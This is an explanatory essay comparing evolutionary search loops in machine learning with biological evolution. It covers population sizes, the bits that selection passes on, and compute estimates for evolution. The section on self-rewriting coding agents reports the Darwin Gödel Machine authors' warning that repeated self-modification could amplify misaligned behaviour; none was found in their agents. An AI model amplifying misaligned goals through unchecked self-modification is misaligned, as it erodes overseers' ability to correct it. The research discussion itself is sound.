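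Averaging combines useful changes from the whole population at once, which no animal population can do, but it cannot preserve separate alternatives. If half the good copies improve by moving one way and half by moving the opposite way, the average may not move. An inferior variant also cannot survive long enough to be improved, whereas it could in the large populations of the 2017 image-classifier search.

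Multiplying population by generations is especially misleading here. About 2,000 updates with a million copies each would test two billion candidates, as many as the human line has tested since its split from chimpanzees, by the lower estimate. An ordinary gradient descent run of 2,000 updates does much the same thing without a population, yet it would count as zero evolutionary trials.

In these runs, as in model merging, the candidates do not learn before the program scores them, so they have no built-in reward that could differ from the score. Researchers can instead apply an evolution strategy to candidates that learn, but then each copy needs its own training, and a million copies require much more compute.

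### Separate lines of descent

The genetic algorithm in *Deep Neuroevolution* is closer to natural selection. Its population was about 1,000 game-playing networks, each with more than four million weights. In each generation, it picked parents at random from the best performers, copied them and randomly changed the copies' weights. It also kept the best network unchanged. It used no averaging or crossover, so different solutions could survive side by side.

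Runs on 13 Atari games each lasted between 348 and 1,834 generations and produced roughly 350,000 to 1.8 million networks. The longest run is comparable in scale with dog breeding. The program stored each network as a list of the random seeds that had produced it, one for every mutation since the start, so the list also recorded the network's line of descent.

The genetic algorithm performed about as well as evolution strategies and two standard reinforcement learning methods. But on two games it beat one of those methods within its first generation, before selection had done much, because its thousand random networks already included one that played well. Large populations can find simple solutions by luck, so a high score on such a game is poor evidence of strong selection. Weights changed only from parent to offspring, so these networks did not learn during their lifetimes either.

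### A trillion small programs

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) evolved learning algorithms themselves. It began with empty programs, changed them at random and copied those that performed best. Its longest search scored on the order of 10^12 programs, which was possible because the programs were short and the tasks were tiny. That is hundreds of times the minimum for the human line since the chimpanzee split and reaches the low end of the estimate for the whole vertebrate line.

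Each program contained instructions for making predictions and for learning from examples, so this evolutionary loop did have an inner learning loop. From nothing, evolution produced neural networks trained by gradient descent. The way programs learned also adapted to the task. They evolved something like dropout on tasks that required protection against memorising the training examples, and a falling learning rate on tasks that required fast learning.

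This is a stronger result on evolved goals than anything in architecture search, because a program's rule for correcting its errors could mutate, so selection could change what the learner minimized. But the learners were very simple. In the main image experiments, they only had to tell two kinds of picture apart, and they had no lasting environment in which to pursue anything. A trillion trials of such a learner are not equivalent to a trillion fish, each of which has to find food and avoid predators for months or years.

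### Mutations from a trained model

In newer searches over programs, a language model writes the changes. FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known early example. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe how it works:

1. The program picks two earlier solutions from a database, favouring high-scoring and short ones.
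2. A language model, whose weights never change, reads both and writes a new one.
3. An evaluator runs the new solution, scores it and discards it if it fails.
4. The database stores the solutions that work, in separate groups called islands. From time to time, the program clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each from a good solution on a surviving one.

The published results took about a million samples from the language model. One result was a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, larger than any previously known.

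A line of descent in FunSearch probably has far fewer steps than the number of programs sampled. If FunSearch chose every parent at random from an archive that only grew, the average line would lengthen with the logarithm of the number of candidates, reaching about 14 steps after a million. Favoring high-scoring parents and restarting the search make the lines longer than that.

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, uses the same kind of loop on longer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a language model that "mutates" some of the better programs and an evaluator that scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct, top-ranked programs return to the database. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) uses "population size" in yet another sense, to mean the maximum number of programs the database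 can hold, so the population includes programs from many rounds.

The number of candidates has fallen sharply as language models have improved. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of samples, compared with FunSearch's million. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from 2025, needed only about 150 to set a record for packing circles into a square. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems, and beating ShinkaEvolve and another open system on six of nine under equal budgets.

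These systems work on different problems, so the fall from a million candidates to 150 is only a rough comparison. As in the architecture searches that used language models, the mutations are not random, so the number of candidates is a poor measure of the strength of selection. Much of the search took place earlier, when people wrote the code that the language model learned from.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

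The Darwin Gödel Machine applies this method to coding agents, programs that use a language model to solve software tasks. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one agent and had it edit its own code. Each new agent went into an archive if it could still edit code. The program chose further parents from the archive, favouring high scorers with few offspring but giving every agent some chance of being chosen.

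A run lasted 80 iterations, each producing one new agent. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Two iterations ran at a time, so no line of descent could be much longer than 40 steps. On a second test, four ran at a time, which lowered the limit to about 20. Even so, a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

Twice in that run, an ancestor of the eventual winner scored worse than its parent. Versions of the system that always built on the latest agent did worse overall. The archive kept temporarily inferior variants available, which a population is supposed to do and an evolution strategy cannot.

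Selection changed the agents' tools, instructions and ways of working, while the underlying language model stayed the same. The system could therefore alter what an agent tried to do on a task, but not the preferences the model had acquired in training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misaligned behaviour over generations. They found no harmful behaviour in their own agents.

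Later systems evolve more of the loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's clade is (the agent and all its descendants). This measure is closer to biological fitness than a test score is, because an agent that scores poorly can still be valuable if its descendants do well. Hyperagents, a 2026 system covered in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), can also edit the procedure that produces the modifications. The lines of descent in both systems are still short by biological standards because testing an agent is slow.

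### Digital organisms

Artificial life researchers build evolving populations inside computers, partly to reproduce the way biological evolution keeps producing new things. In Avida, the organisms are short programs that copy themselves. Copying errors introduce mutations, and the organisms compete for space and processor time. No outside program picks the parents, so fitness is close to the biological sense of the term. However, the experimenters decide which abilities earn an organism extra processor time.

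Richard Lenski, who founded the bacterial experiment, ran an Avida study with Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami, *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). They evolved 50 populations, each with up to 3,600 organisms at a time, for on the order of 10,000 generations. That is within a factor of ten of the number of generations in the bacterial experiment and far more than in any loop above with a reported generation count. Tens of millions of organisms were tested in each population over its run.

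The most complex rewarded ability, a logical comparison of two numbers, evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. When the experimenters rewarded only this ability and not the simpler ones that led up to it, it evolved in none of 50. The populations had the same size and about the same time in both cases, so the difference came from rewarding the intermediate steps.

Some simulations do without even that reward. *Computational Life* (2024), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, describes a simulation that started with 131,072 short strings of random code. It repeatedly joined two strings at random, ran the result as a program that could overwrite itself, and separated them again. In about 40% of runs, programs that copied themselves appeared and took over within 16,000 rounds. The rounds are not generations, because there were no parents or offspring until those programs appeared.

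Digital organisms like these mostly follow fixed instructions throughout their lives. Later Avida experiments evolved simple associative learning, and other simulations evolved the reward function of a small learning agent, but none of these learners is as capable as a vertebrate brain. Long lines of descent have so far been practical only when each lifetime takes very little computation.

Each of the larger loops therefore comes close to biological evolution in at most one respect, and none combines a large, varied population, a long line of descent and capable learners.

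| Loop | Count | Closest biological figure | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy, training from scratch | 1,048,576 copies per update | Usual effective size of the fruit fly, about a million | More than one surviving line; learning before scoring |
| Evolution strategy, fine-tuning | 30 copies, 500 to 1,000 updates | None | A large population; learning before scoring |
| Genetic algorithm on Atari | About 1,000 networks, 348 to 1,834 generations | Dog breeding, a few thousand generations at most | Learning during a lifetime |
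| AutoML-Zero | About 10^12 programs | Low estimate for the vertebrate line, 10^12 individuals | Learners that can do more than small tasks |
| FunSearch | About 10^6 programs | None | Blind mutation; learning during a lifetime |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 new agents, at most about 40 generations | None | A large population; changes to the model's weights |
| Avida, 2003 | 3,600 organisms, about 10^4 generations | *E. coli* experiment, 73,500 generations | Learning during a lifetime |
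| Random code, 2024 | 131,072 strings | Common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, effective size 198,000 | Generations from the start; learning during a lifetime |

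## How much information selection can pass on in a generation

Counts of candidates and generations don't show how selective each round is. A loop that copies only the best of 25 candidates passes on more information per round than one that discards only the worst. This information can be measured in bits for both machine loops and living populations. In information theory, one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

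*Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (Watkins, 2008) uses a thought experiment to explain why selection can be measured this way. Alice, an imprisoned geneticist, can send a message only by breeding wild fruit flies. For many generations she chooses which flies reproduce, and then she releases them. Her colleague Bob catches one, reads its genome and decodes the message. Everything Bob learns must have entered the genome through Alice's choices of parents, so the longest message she can send measures how much information selection can write into a genome.

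### Bits per round

If selection does nothing, each of N candidates can expect an equal share, 1/N, of the copies in the next round. Selection gives candidate i a share qᵢ instead. Selection information is the relative entropy between the two sets of shares, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions lies from another:

Σ qᵢ log₂(N qᵢ)

The information that selection passes on in a generation is zero when all N candidates get equal shares of the copies, and log₂ N bits when one candidate gets every copy. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, use the same quantity for natural populations and call it the cost of selection. In *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012), Steven Frank argues that biologists should read the basic equations of selection as describing how populations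 accumulate information about their environment.

The formula gives simple answers for the rules that most loops use.

- *Keep the best fraction p and copy the survivors equally.* Each of the pN survivors has a share of 1/(pN), so the round passes on log₂(1/p) bits. Keeping half gives 1 bit, and keeping a tenth gives 3.3.
- *Replace the bottom fifth with copies of the top fifth.* This is one of the rules in population-based training. Workers in the top fifth end up with a share of 2/N each, the middle three fifths stay at 1/N, and the bottom fifth get nothing. Only the top fifth adds to the sum, because log₂ 1 is zero. The total is 0.2N × (2/N) × log₂ 2, or 0.4 bits.
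- *Pick S candidates at random and copy the best.* Rank a large population from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The winner ranks below u only if all S candidates do, which has probability u^S, so winners are spread over the ranks with density S·u^(S−1), where equal copying would give a density of 1. The average of the logarithm of that density over the winners is log₂ S − (1 − 1/S) × log₂ e. This comes to 0.28 bits for S = 2 and 3.3 bits for S = 25.

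Under the last rule, the number of bits passed on grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Picking the best of a trillion random candidates in one step would pass on about 38 bits. Twelve successive rounds of picking the best of 25 pass on 39 bits with only 300 candidates in total, so the length of a line of descent matters much more than the number of candidates tried.

### Totals for the machine loops

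Population-based training with 200 rounds passes on at most about 80 bits. The version in which a worker compares itself with one other worker chosen at random passes on at most 0.28 bits a round, or 56 bits in total. In the 2026 language-model runs, each replacement gave one learner's place to another. With 8 learners, each replacement passed on (2/8) × log₂ 2, or 0.25 bits, so 82 replacements passed on about 20 bits. With 16 learners, each replacement passed on half as much, so the total rose only slightly, to about 22 bits over 180 replacements.

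The AmoebaNet search chose the best of 25 networks as the parent at each step. Over the roughly 40 generations in a line of descent, selection passed on about 130 bits. On a single processor, the same search would have had lines of 200 to 400 generations and passed on 650 to 1,300 bits. The search chose a parent 19,900 times, and these choices carried about 65,000 bits in total, but most of them were in lines that later died out. The networks never exchanged parts, so whatever selection had found in those lines was lost.

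All these figures are on the generous side, because scores are noisy and some of the selection rewarded luck.

### The biological speed limit

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how much fitness a population loses while a better gene variant replaces an old one. During the replacement, carriers of the old variant must die or fail to breed more often than the rest. *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* (Barton and Paixão, 2013) lists his result among the field's key formulas. The total loss of fitness over all the generations is about ln(1/p₀), where p₀ is the better variant's starting frequency. This total doesn't depend on the strength of the advantage, because a weaker advantage means a smaller loss per generation but a longer replacement.

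By this formula, spreading a variant from one individual in 10,000 to the whole population requires deaths or failures to breed equal to about 9.2 times the population. If a tenth of the population can be lost this way each generation, the change takes about 90 generations. Going from 1 in 10,000 to everyone is an information gain of log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, which is 9.2 divided by the natural logarithm of 2.

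Motoo Kimura built on this link in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He showed that a population gains information at a rate proportional to the fitness it loses through such replacements. He used a theoretical argument to estimate this loss at 0.199 per generation, which corresponds to a gain of 0.29 bits. He estimated that the ancestors of higher animals had accumulated about 10^8 bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian, which is consistent with a generation length of around a year.

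*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a limit that Worden first published in 1995. The limit depends only on how many offspring a species has. If a mating pair has N offspring on average and the population stays the same size, two of them replace the parents. Selection can at most determine which two, so the limit is log₂(N/2) bits per generation. This is the formula above for keeping the best fraction, with p = 2/N. The limit is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* uses the same reasoning to estimate a limit of around 1 bit per generation for mammals, shared among all the variants under selection. Yudkowsky later added that simulations had failed to match the limit.

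Worden counts only information that shows in bodies and behaviour. If half of a species has blue eyes and half brown, and selection makes all the eyes blue, the species has gained one bit. He supposes that a tenth of a bit per generation went into the brain over about 100 million generations of animals, which gives an upper limit of about 10 million bits for the design of any animal brain. By coincidence, a bacterial genome of five million letters can also hold at most that much, according to *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025).

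At 1 bit per generation, the human line has gained at most 200,000 to 350,000 bits since it split from chimpanzees, and the vertebrate line that led to humans has gained at most 100 to 500 million bits. A 2017 run of population-based training passed on as much information as the human line could gain in 80 generations, or about 2,000 years.

### How recombination raises the limit

The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sexual species can gain far more than 1 bit per generation. In his model, a genome has G positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Each generation, the population doubles and the fitter half survives. MacKay found that a population gains about 1 bit per generation through mutation alone, but on the order of √G bits with recombination.

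With G = 10,000 and random starting genomes, individuals have 5,000 good positions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half average about 40 more than their whole generation, so the next generation starts near 5,040. If reproduction shuffles the genes thoroughly, the spread recovers and selection can act again in the same way. In a large population, every position becomes good after about 200 generations. By then selection has settled 10,000 yes-or-no choices while passing on only about 200 bits along any one line of descent.

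The extra information comes from the rest of the population. Selection determines the parents of every child, which amounts to N choices per generation if there are N children. In an asexual population, most of these choices have no lasting effect because the lines they favour die out. Recombination lets one descendant inherit variants that selection favoured in many different lines.

Worden argues that counting "good" positions, as MacKay's model does, is not a proper measure of information, because no observer could tell which positions are good. His main objection is that fitness is not a sum of separate contributions from each position. A protein's folding depends on its whole sequence, a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme is missing, and an eye or a brain needs many parts to fit together. He concludes that MacKay's result is irrelevant to any living species.

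Part of this objection is too strong. If genes multiply fitness rather than add to it, their effects still add on a logarithmic scale, and the same individuals make up the fitter half of the population. The model fails only when one improvement is useless without another. Breeding evidence also favours MacKay more than Worden allows. Barton and Paixão show results from selection experiments on maize, mice and fruit flies, in which a theory that adds up the effects of many genes predicted the change over 50 generations to within 10 to 20%, even though the traits were unlikely to be truly additive.

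Worden imagines a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and evolves in ten steps of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2%. A step that begins in one individual in 16 takes about 130 generations to reach half the population, so ten steps take about 1,300 generations and the species gains 0.03 bits per generation. This assumes that the steps must happen one after another. If each were useful by itself, recombination would let all ten spread at once, in about 130 generations. Recombination should therefore help a great deal with traits that many genes raise or lower, such as the strength of a drive, and much less with building a new organ.

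### The 2022 bound

Hledík and colleagues proved a general limit that explains much of the disagreement. They define the information in a population as the difference between where evolution takes it with selection and where mutation and drift alone would take it. This information can grow in one generation by at most k × N × C bits, where N is the population size and C is the selection information defined above. The factor k is 1 for asexual species and 2 where selection acts on both parents. The limit is about N times higher than Kimura's and Worden's.

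A population gets near this limit only when selection on each gene is weak. Suppose one individual in 100 carries a useful variant. If selection lets only that individual breed, the variant takes over at once, which uses 6.6 bits of selection and gains 6.6 bits of information. Much weaker selection can gain up to 100 bits of information for each bit of selection used. Most of strong selection goes into making the variant spread quickly, which doesn't change the final genome. Kimura and Worden found the stricter limit because they used models without chance events, in which this waste is unavoidable.

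In one of their simulations, a population of 40 had 1,000 genes, free recombination and very weak selection on each gene. It maintained 88 bits of information while using 0.0012 bits per generation. Each gene held less than a tenth of a bit, so no single gene was settled, but together they moved the trait far from its random value. At that rate, the population would have used only about 6 bits over the 5,000 generations the researchers allowed for it to settle.

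By the same formula, a population of 10,000 people could in theory gain 600 bits per generation at a selection cost of 0.03, enough to fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was strong and some later changed direction.

Population-based training could in principle exceed 80 bits, since the 2022 bound would allow 45 times as much with 45 workers. But a run can approach that figure only by selecting weakly on many inherited elements. Population-based training usually varies one to four hyperparameters and doubles the share of its top workers every round, so its gain should stay close to one bit of information per bit of selection. The same goes for architecture searches that copy one parent at a time.

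Evolution strategies come closer to the favourable case. They spread weak selection over millions or billions of weights, and averaging the copies serves the same function as recombination. If an update averaged the better half of 30 copies, it could gain up to 30 bits instead of 1, and 500 updates could gain up to 15,000. But the networks in the runs described so far had no built-in reward that the extra information could change.

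### Keeping what selection has gained

Mutation also destroys information, and selection has to replace it. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) notes that the reproductive rate limits how much information a population can maintain against mutation, and that recombination and interactions between genes can relax this limit. In Watkins's model, the amount grows with (log N)/u in an asexual population and with 1/u² under thorough recombination, where N is the population size and u is the chance that any one position mutates. At a mutation rate of 0.001, a population of 500 would maintain several thousand bits without recombination and more than 100,000 with it, provided the genome is long enough.

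Population-based training usually multiplies every hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 after each copy. With mutations this large, selection can keep a value in a good range but cannot hold it much more precisely.

Barton and Paixão also work out how best to use a fixed number of evaluations, again for a recombining population in which the effects of many genes add up. If the population size stays constant, it is best to keep the top 27% each generation, and both the ideal population size and the total improvement grow with the square root of the number of evaluations. For 20,000 evaluations, the number AmoebaNet used, the formula gives about 170 candidates for about 120 generations. The theory leaves out new mutations, which AmoebaNet relied on, so it is at best a rough guide to such searches.

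### Differences too small for selection

A population also has a *drift limit*, the size of advantage below which chance largely decides which variants spread. In an asexual population of N, a new variant with no effect has a 1-in-N chance of eventually taking over, and an advantage has to be around 1/N or larger to improve those odds much. For 30 agents, the limit is about 3%. A variant with a 3% advantage is about twice as likely to take over as one with no effect, while a variant with a 0.3% advantage is only 10% more likely.

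In a species with two copies of each gene, the limit is 1/(2Ne), or 0.005% for an effective size of 10,000, the usual figure for humans. Selection in the human line could therefore act on effects several hundred times smaller than it can in a population of 30 agents. The change at the limit is gradual, though. Hledík and colleagues found that the information held at a gene rises most steeply around the limit. In their simulation with 40 individuals, each gene's advantage was below the limit, but selection on a thousand such genes still had a large combined effect.

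These percentages refer to the number of copies a variant leaves, which in a machine loop can differ greatly from its advantage in score. If the program could measure scores perfectly, a slightly better model would win every comparison. But if two models each answer a separate set of 1,000 questions and get about half of them right, a model that is truly better by a tenth of a percentage point wins only about 51.8% of comparisons, before counting the noise that real training adds. A loop that always copies the higher scorer of two would then give it an advantage of about 3.6% per round, close to the limit for 30 agents.

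In short runs, time limits selection more than drift does. A variant that starts in one of 45 workers must leave about 20% more copies than its rivals in every generation to reach nearly all of them within 40 generations. A change to a learner's reward that improved its score only slightly would not have time to spread, even if chance did not eliminate it first.

### How much there is to specify

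Selection can supply 80 bits, well above the 5 to 20 needed to set one to four hyperparameters. The learning rates on DeepMind Lab, for example, span about 28 steps of 20%, so picking one takes about 5 bits. The estimate assumes that each hyperparameter needs the same number.

The table uses the same 5 bits for every adjustable setting. For the searches over layouts, it gives the logarithm of the number of possible designs. The biological rows use Worden's rate of 1 bit per generation, and the merging row is based on the assumption that each round keeps the top half.

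| Loop | Bits from selection | Bits to specify one description |
|---|---|---|
| Population-based training, 2017 | Up to 80 | 5 to 20 |
| Population-based training of language models, 2026 | About 20 | About 270 |
| Model merging with six settings | About 110 | About 30 |
| AmoebaNet, 2018 | About 130 | 98 |
| Evolved Transformer, 2019 | Up to about 210 from choosing parents | 385 |
| Human line since the chimpanzee split | Up to 350,000 | 6×10^9 |
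| Vertebrate line leading to humans | 10^8 to 5×10^8 | 6×10^9 |

A loop does not have to supply all the information in the last column, because many descriptions work equally well and most searches start from a good one. But the comparison fits two of these cases. The language-model runs had only about 20 bits of selection to adjust about 55 settings, and most of their improvement came from copying trained weights. The Evolved Transformer search started from the ordinary Transformer, and in the paper's trials, searches that started from random designs never did as well.

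The number of bits needed to specify a reward function depends on what already exists. If engineers have already written ten reward terms and selection only has to weight them, 50 bits are enough. If the learner already recognises a thousand kinds of object or event, making one of them rewarding takes about 10 bits, plus a few to set how rewarding it is. But if selection must also build the recogniser from raw pixels, it needs thousands of bits or more.

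The animal brain is the only available yardstick for a whole learning system with its drives. Worden's limit of 10 million bits is 125,000 times what a 2017 run of population-based training supplied. His limit may be too low if recombination contributed heavily to the brain's evolution, and an engineer might manage with a far simpler design than a brain. Under either correction, a machine loop that supplies 100 bits would still fall far short of building such a system from nothing.

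### Testing the "dozens of bits"

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes considers an outer loop that starts a learner from scratch, lets it learn until it is as capable as a person, then edits the learning algorithm and starts again. He expects each run to take at least weeks or months, and possibly more than a year. An outer loop this slow would receive "only dozens of bits of information", enough to tune hyperparameters within a human-made design but not to invent a learning algorithm.

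The formulas above make it possible to check his figure. Suppose that a project lasts ten years.

| Length of one learner's run | Generations in ten years | Bits, replacing the bottom fifth | Bits, copying the best of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 260 | 104 | 850 |
| One month | 120 | 48 | 390 |
| One year | 10 | 4 | 33 |

Byrnes's figure of "dozens" of bits is right for gentle selection with month-long runs and for strong selection with year-long runs. Strong selection with shorter runs would give hundreds of bits. Each extra bit per generation requires about twice as many learners, so much higher totals are hard to reach. To reach 1,000 bits in ten years of month-long runs, a project would have to pick the best of almost 900 learners every month.

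His figure covers only what selection passes on. If a person or a language model revises the design based on the training records, far more information can get back into it, though this is closer to engineering than to natural selection.

Even a few hundred bits would be too little to design a complicated learning system from scratch, so the exact number hardly affects that part of Byrnes's argument. But a slow outer loop can still give a learner new goals if people have already built the learner and left its reward adjustable, because a few dozen bits are then enough to change what it pursues.

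## What a generation costs when every individual must learn

A reward affects a learner's fitness only through what the learner then learns and does. To compare two versions of hunger, an outer loop has to build learners with each version, let them learn, and compare their fitness. Cotra uses the term *effective horizon length* for the amount of experience a learner must go through before anyone can tell whether a change to it has helped. For a model learning to write grammatical English, the horizon is roughly one token, because each prediction can be checked against the next token of the text. For natural selection, it is a generation. A loop that selects rewards has a similarly long horizon, so each comparison requires a large amount of learning.

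### Cotra's estimate of evolution's computation

Cotra estimated how much computation animal brains have done since the first neurons appeared. She multiplied three rough numbers:

- *Time:* 10^16 seconds. She dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, which is nearer 2×10^16 seconds, but a factor of two hardly matters here.
- *Population:* 10^21 animals alive at any moment, the middle of a range of estimates for nematodes, which are mostly tiny worms.
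- *Computation per animal:* 10^4 FLOP per second, a guess for a worm whose neurons have about 7,500 connections.

Cotra's estimate of the total computation done over evolutionary history is 10^41 FLOP. Today's seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP per second each, do nearly as much computation as all the nematodes. But humans were rare or absent for almost the whole period, so Cotra used a nematode as the average ancestor.

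She thinks engineers could get the same result with less computation. Habitats determined how many animals lived, and nobody chose those numbers to save computation. Survival in the wild is also a noisy test of ability, and an artificial test could be less noisy. But her estimate leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and simulating the DNA of the simplest animals might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

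The population figure is the weakest part of Cotra's estimate when it is applied to the origin of goals. Her 10^21 animals belong to a vast number of separate species, most of which were not ancestors of mammals. Her total includes all the computation that animal brains did, most of which contributed nothing to human drives.

### Corrections in both directions

Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022), argues that anyone who reran evolution would have to simulate the environment that neurons respond to as well as the neurons themselves, just as a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board. He does not give a total because nobody knows how detailed the environment must be. It might be something like Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5×10^11 FLOP per second, or a whole planet with an atmosphere.

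Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected the criticisms and worked out their effects. They estimate that running Minecraft for the whole period would add 5×10^27 FLOP, and simulating the Earth's atmosphere would add 4×10^29. Neither would noticeably change a total of 10^41. But the Minecraft estimate assumes that 10^21 animals share one copy. If every animal needed its own copy, simulating the worlds would take 50 million times as much computation as simulating the neurons.

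Jennifer Lin, another critic they discuss, adds that a rerun would need simulated bodies to connect brains to the world. It would also need a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution searched, which nobody knows how to specify. One blogger estimated that simulating every atom would take 10^60 FLOP, but most of those atoms did not affect how brains evolved.

Ege Erdil instead estimated evolution's computation from the Earth's energy budget, which is about 4×10^24 joules a year. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. At a temperature of 3 kelvin, a year's energy would be enough for 10^47 erasures. Erdil cut this by about eleven orders of magnitude because one FLOP takes hundreds of erasures, real systems run far above the limit, most of the energy does nothing for evolution, and the Earth is about 100 times warmer than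 3 kelvin. That left 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a human body, which they expect to get more computation from a joule than the Earth does on average. Their upper bound is 2×10^40 FLOP and their best guess is about 2×10^37. A body that uses 100 watts and does 10^15 FLOP per second gets 10^13 FLOP from each joule, so a billion years of Erdil's energy budget would allow 4×10^46 FLOP, about two million times their upper bound. The upper bound must therefore include a further reduction, presumably because little of the energy reaches an animal. That reduction is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on a guess about ecology as well as on thermodynamics.

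### The largest training runs

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, lists the training run for the language model Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Larger runs have probably taken place since. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the largest models of 2026 take about 1.3×10^27 FLOP to train, and gives Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the most likely example.

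On Cotra's figures, animal brains did 10^25 FLOP every second. The Grok 4 run therefore used as much compute as about 50 seconds of evolution, or about two minutes on the larger estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt make a similar comparison for GPT-4 and find it hard to take seriously, because it implies that GPT-4 should be about as capable as the best worm. Gradient descent clearly gets far more ability out of each FLOP than evolution did. A total like 10^41 FLOP is thus the compute required by evolution's method, and other methods may reach the same abilities with far less.

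Epoch AI finds that the training computation of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a single run would reach 10^41 FLOP about 20 years after Grok 4. That growth will be hard to sustain because, according to Epoch AI, about a third of it since 2018 has come from longer training runs, and runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense. Epoch AI expects developers to reach that limit around 2027.

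### The human line on its own

A calculation for one lineage gives a much smaller total. An effective population of 10^4 over the 3×10^5 generations since the split from chimpanzees makes 3×10^9 lifetimes. Cotra puts a human lifetime at 10^24 FLOP, based on a brain that does 10^15 FLOP per second for 32 years. The total for the lineage is then 3×10^33 FLOP, about six million times the Grok 4 training run.

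The human brain's computing rate is the least certain part of the estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a range of 10^12 to 7×10^21 FLOP per second, which would put the lineage's total between 3×10^30 and 2×10^40 FLOP. Earlier ancestors had smaller brains, but their effective population near the split was perhaps 20 times larger.

Most drives are older than the human line, so the vertebrate line matters more. The compute it requires does not depend on generation length, because shorter generations mean proportionally more of them. Each place in the population is equivalent to one brain running for 500 million years, or 1.6×10^16 seconds. Cotra's figures imply about 10^12 FLOP per second for a mouse brain. If the average ancestor had a brain of that size, which is probably an overestimate, a population of 10^4 to 10^6 would take between 2×10^32 and 2×10^34 FLOP, about as much as a few million years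 of evolution with large brains.

| Case | FLOP | Compared with the Grok 4 run |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^24 | 1/500 |
| Vertebrate line, mouse-sized brains | 2×10^32 to 2×10^34 | 4×10^5 to 4×10^7 times |
| Human line since the chimpanzee split | 3×10^33 | 6×10^6 times |
| All animals, Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bound | 2×10^40 | 4×10^13 times |
| All animals, Cotra | 10^41 | 2×10^14 times |
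| Energy estimate, Erdil | 10^45 | 2×10^18 times |

### Three billion small learners

If a developer spread 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4, over the same 3×10^9 lifetimes, each learner would get about 3×10^16 FLOP. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per step, so an agent with a million parameters could learn for about 5×10^9 steps. At two steps a second, that is about 80 years of experience. The agent would be small, with a quarter as many weights as the Atari players that researchers evolved in 2017.

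| Learner | FLOP per lifetime | Lifetimes for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain, 32 years | 10^24 | 100 |
| Mouse-sized brain, one year | 3×10^19 | 3×10^6 |
| Agent with a million parameters, 5×10^9 steps | 3×10^16 | 3×10^9 |
| Nematode, three weeks | 2×10^10 | 5×10^15 |

At human scale, the budget covers 10 individuals and 10 generations. At mouse scale, it covers 300 individuals and 10,000 generations, if a machine could learn as efficiently as a mouse. Machines have usually needed far more experience than animals. Cotra notes that AlphaStar trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes, and OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 on 200. If a mouse-sized learner needed 1,000 times a mouse's experience, the budget would cover only 3,000 lifetimes.

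Sempere's objection is strong here, because the figures for small agents leave out the compute needed to simulate their world. If Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, each step takes about 2.5×10^10 FLOP, some 4,000 times as much as the agent's learning. The compute budget would then give each agent less than a day in the game. Such a loop would need a very simple world, perhaps a grid with food and hazards, where simulating a step takes less compute than the agent does.

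Time is the other obstacle, because fitting 300,000 generations into a year leaves only about 105 seconds for each. An agent that took its 5×10^9 steps one after another would need to take about 50 million a second, which is far too fast for a network of this size. The agent could instead gather experience in thousands of copies of the world at once, as many reinforcement learning programs do, or have a much shorter lifetime.

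No one appears to have run a loop on this scale. The architecture searches trained far fewer networks, and AutoML-Zero's learners were far simpler. A smaller version would need much less compute. With 10^21 FLOP, about half of what the Primer search used, a laboratory could run 1,000 agents of 10,000 parameters each for 10,000 generations, and each agent could learn for more than a billion steps. That would match the number of generations in the 2003 Avida study and add learning within each lifetime.

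### Why Byrnes expects people to do the design work

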